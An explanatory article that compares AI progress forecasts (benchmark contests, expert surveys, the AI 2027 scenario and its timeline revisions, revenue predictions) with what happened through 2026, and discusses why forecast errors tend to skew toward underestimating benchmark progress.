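Enough forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates that we can compare them with what happened. Some were of benchmark scores, such as Finnveden's, which was based on GPT-3's results. Others were about what AI would be able to do in practice, or how it would affect the economy and society. Most of the forecasts below are people's judgements rather than the output of a formula, though many forecasters started from a trend.

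### Scores on tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The 60 to 70 entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, the second of which is a set of mathematics contest problems with no multiple-choice options to guess from. The table gives the first year's results.

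| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. But almost all of the rise on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast for MATH would have been too high.

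By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups of forecasters and Steinhardt himself. He had published his forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. According to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the Metaculus median for MMLU was 83%. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would result from simply combining the methods of two existing models.

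The second contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also took place in 2022. It had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what later happened.

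| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse partly because they had missed some news. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had not taken account of Minerva. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. This mildly supports extrapolation, but the rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did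 not happen.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of that year. The respondents were unusually confident in AI, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

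| Benchmark | Score at the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Many respondents had thought companies would hesitate to report Cybench scores that showed skill at hacking. They also expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as scores often do in the middle of an S-curve, but those scores did not.

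Other forecasters still expected much slower progress. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but lower than what AI Digest's respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

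Todd blames two mistakes. He did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the older trend. He also expected low scores to keep rising by the same number of points. Under the sigmoid that the ECI uses, a one-unit rise in capability on a test with a slope of 1 raises a score of 2% to about 5% and a score of 10% to about 23%. A forecast that assumes a three-point gain will be followed by another three-point gain will therefore be far too low.

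Time horizons also beat most forecasts in 2026. Todd's panel mostly expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of the year, and models passed that in April. His own forecast of six hours looked on track in October. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra forecast in January that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by year-end, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

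Earlier, progress had been slower than one forecaster thought it might be. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2.3 hours. Greenblatt had taken the faster scenario seriously, though it was not his central forecast. The result shows that expecting faster progress would not always have made forecasts more accurate.

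### What AI can do in practice

The largest miss concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

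His belief that benchmarks overstate real ability therefore made his forecast worse, at least in mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar error in software. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on projects that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, he estimates that it is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, and he sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly. That gap is far smaller than Naam's. A forecaster who started from the benchmark could have predicted too little or too much progress, depending on the kind of work.

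Todd finds that AI company leaders are the main group to have been too optimistic, though only slightly. By his estimate, what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Such statements can be hard to score. According to Observer (2026), Dario Amodei said at Davos in January that the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. Whether he was right depends on what counts as handling the work, since AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's October figures.

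Even predictions that look precise can be hard to judge. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. As AI proved theorems during the summer, she decided that she had been wrong, but when she checked, the answer was less clear than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

AI Digest's survey avoided some of the ambiguity by asking how OpenAI would classify its own models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance for the rating of how well models act on their own. Both rose, as did the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which went from medium to high. Respondents had given that only a 30% chance, and Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. But OpenAI decided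 these ratings itself, and it removed a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

### Revenue, jobs and public concern

AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI revenue, which is evidence against the view that forecasters exaggerated AI's practical effects. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents used, would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

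The same thing happened in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion between them by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies is the only one he thinks may have been too optimistic.

Forecasts of the wider economy look better because Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most had expected. Observer argues that disruption has already begun for young workers, citing an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent US graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. That comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

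AI Digest's respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They predicted 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, hardly more than the year before.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) combines forecasts of all these kinds in a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025.

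They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Different ways of combining the paces within and across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions without grouping them gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

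The results for separate predictions varied a lot:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they had intended, but 0.66 times the pace of the one they had published, because the original graph contained an error.
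- AI sped up AI research much less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

A critic calculated from their figures that this last quantity had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmarks and data centres were raising the average. This quantity was also the most important one for a scenario about AI automating its own development.

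A pace converts easily into a date:

new date = publication date + (time in the scenario ÷ pace)

The year 2027 begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

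In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. At that pace the same events would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench that had missed badly, so faster progress explains only part of the rise from 65%.

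Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up, including its prediction that AI agents would look impressive but struggle to find ordinary users. It also predicted that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which has not happened as far as its authors know. They say their biggest error was in predicting how important AI would be to the public.

They graded their own work and may have been generous in deciding whether a description came true. But a pace below 1 does not mean their forecast was wrong. They chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also gave some weight to much slower progress. They should therefore have expected progress to be slower than the scenario more often than not.

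### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published revised dates several times since. The revisions are hard to follow because they use different milestones. One milestone is an automated coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which is AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

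| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates had first moved later. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task to 2033, after corrections to the group's forecasting model and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from a new forecasting model. When the group published that model, Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and his own estimate was now around 2030, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January.

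Three months later, the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shift mainly to METR's enlarged task suite and the results of new models, especially Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that second change brings the date forward by about six months, though it reflects his judgement of what an automated coder requires rather than measured progress.

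In August the dates moved only slightly, but the method changed. The group had lost confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows which one corresponds to an automated coder. It now gave most weight to the factor *U* by which AI speeds up coding, and assumed that U − 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(U needed − 1) ÷ (U now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2×, a speed-up of 20× for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028, but the present speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported about 4×, and their surveys implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, which together bring the date forward to May 2027. METR's second developer trial gave 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower limit. With a doubling time of five months, that figure puts the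 date in 2030.

Forecasts based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the central figures in METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

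They checked this with several other extrapolations, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so they are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of fast scenarios who said METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the group should have moved its dates months earlier, based on what the companies had already said.

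In August the group judged that the speed-up AI gives to research was well behind the scenario's schedule. In November it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of schedule. Three months is too short for the speed-up itself to have changed that much, so most of the revision probably reflects how little anyone had known about it. The size of the speed-up has a large effect on the forecast date.

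### Whether the errors run in one direction

Many people think forecasters underestimate progress in test scores and expect practical effects too soon. The record fits the claim about test scores fairly well. Of the nine score forecasts from Hypermind and AI Digest in the tables above, five were too low, two were too high and two were nearly exact. The four largest errors were all underestimates, of 10 to 38 points, while the two overestimates were off by 4 and 7 points.

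Forecasters underestimated revenue and progress in mathematics, and were about right on GDP and jobs. They expected too much in areas such as public concern about AI and China's response, where the outcome depended on the attention of people outside the AI industry. These few cases are weak evidence of how quickly a typical business will reorganise its work around AI.

The way people ask and score such questions also makes forecasts look too slow. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so when the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Organisers also like new, hard benchmarks, where scores have the most room to rise.

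The timing of the scoring adds to this. A forecast that models will reach 24 hours by December can prove too low as early as March, but it can't prove too high until December. In October, Todd scored many forecasts for the end of 2026, and Cotra revisited hers in February and again in the summer, so the early misses they found were bound to be mostly forecasts that were too slow. The AI Digest forecasts, which were also the most accurate, avoid this problem because Epoch AI scored them all after the year had ended.

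The forecasts are not fully independent. One model can settle several questions at once, as Minerva nearly did in 2022, and some forecasters appear more than once. Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, and Lifland entered Steinhardt's contest before he helped write AI 2027.

Questions that run for several years are the most relevant to advanced AI, but few of them have answers yet. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of 111 questions written in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023. Accuracy on short-term questions is also a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted scores about as well as those who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and views on long-term risks. Its next large group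 of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
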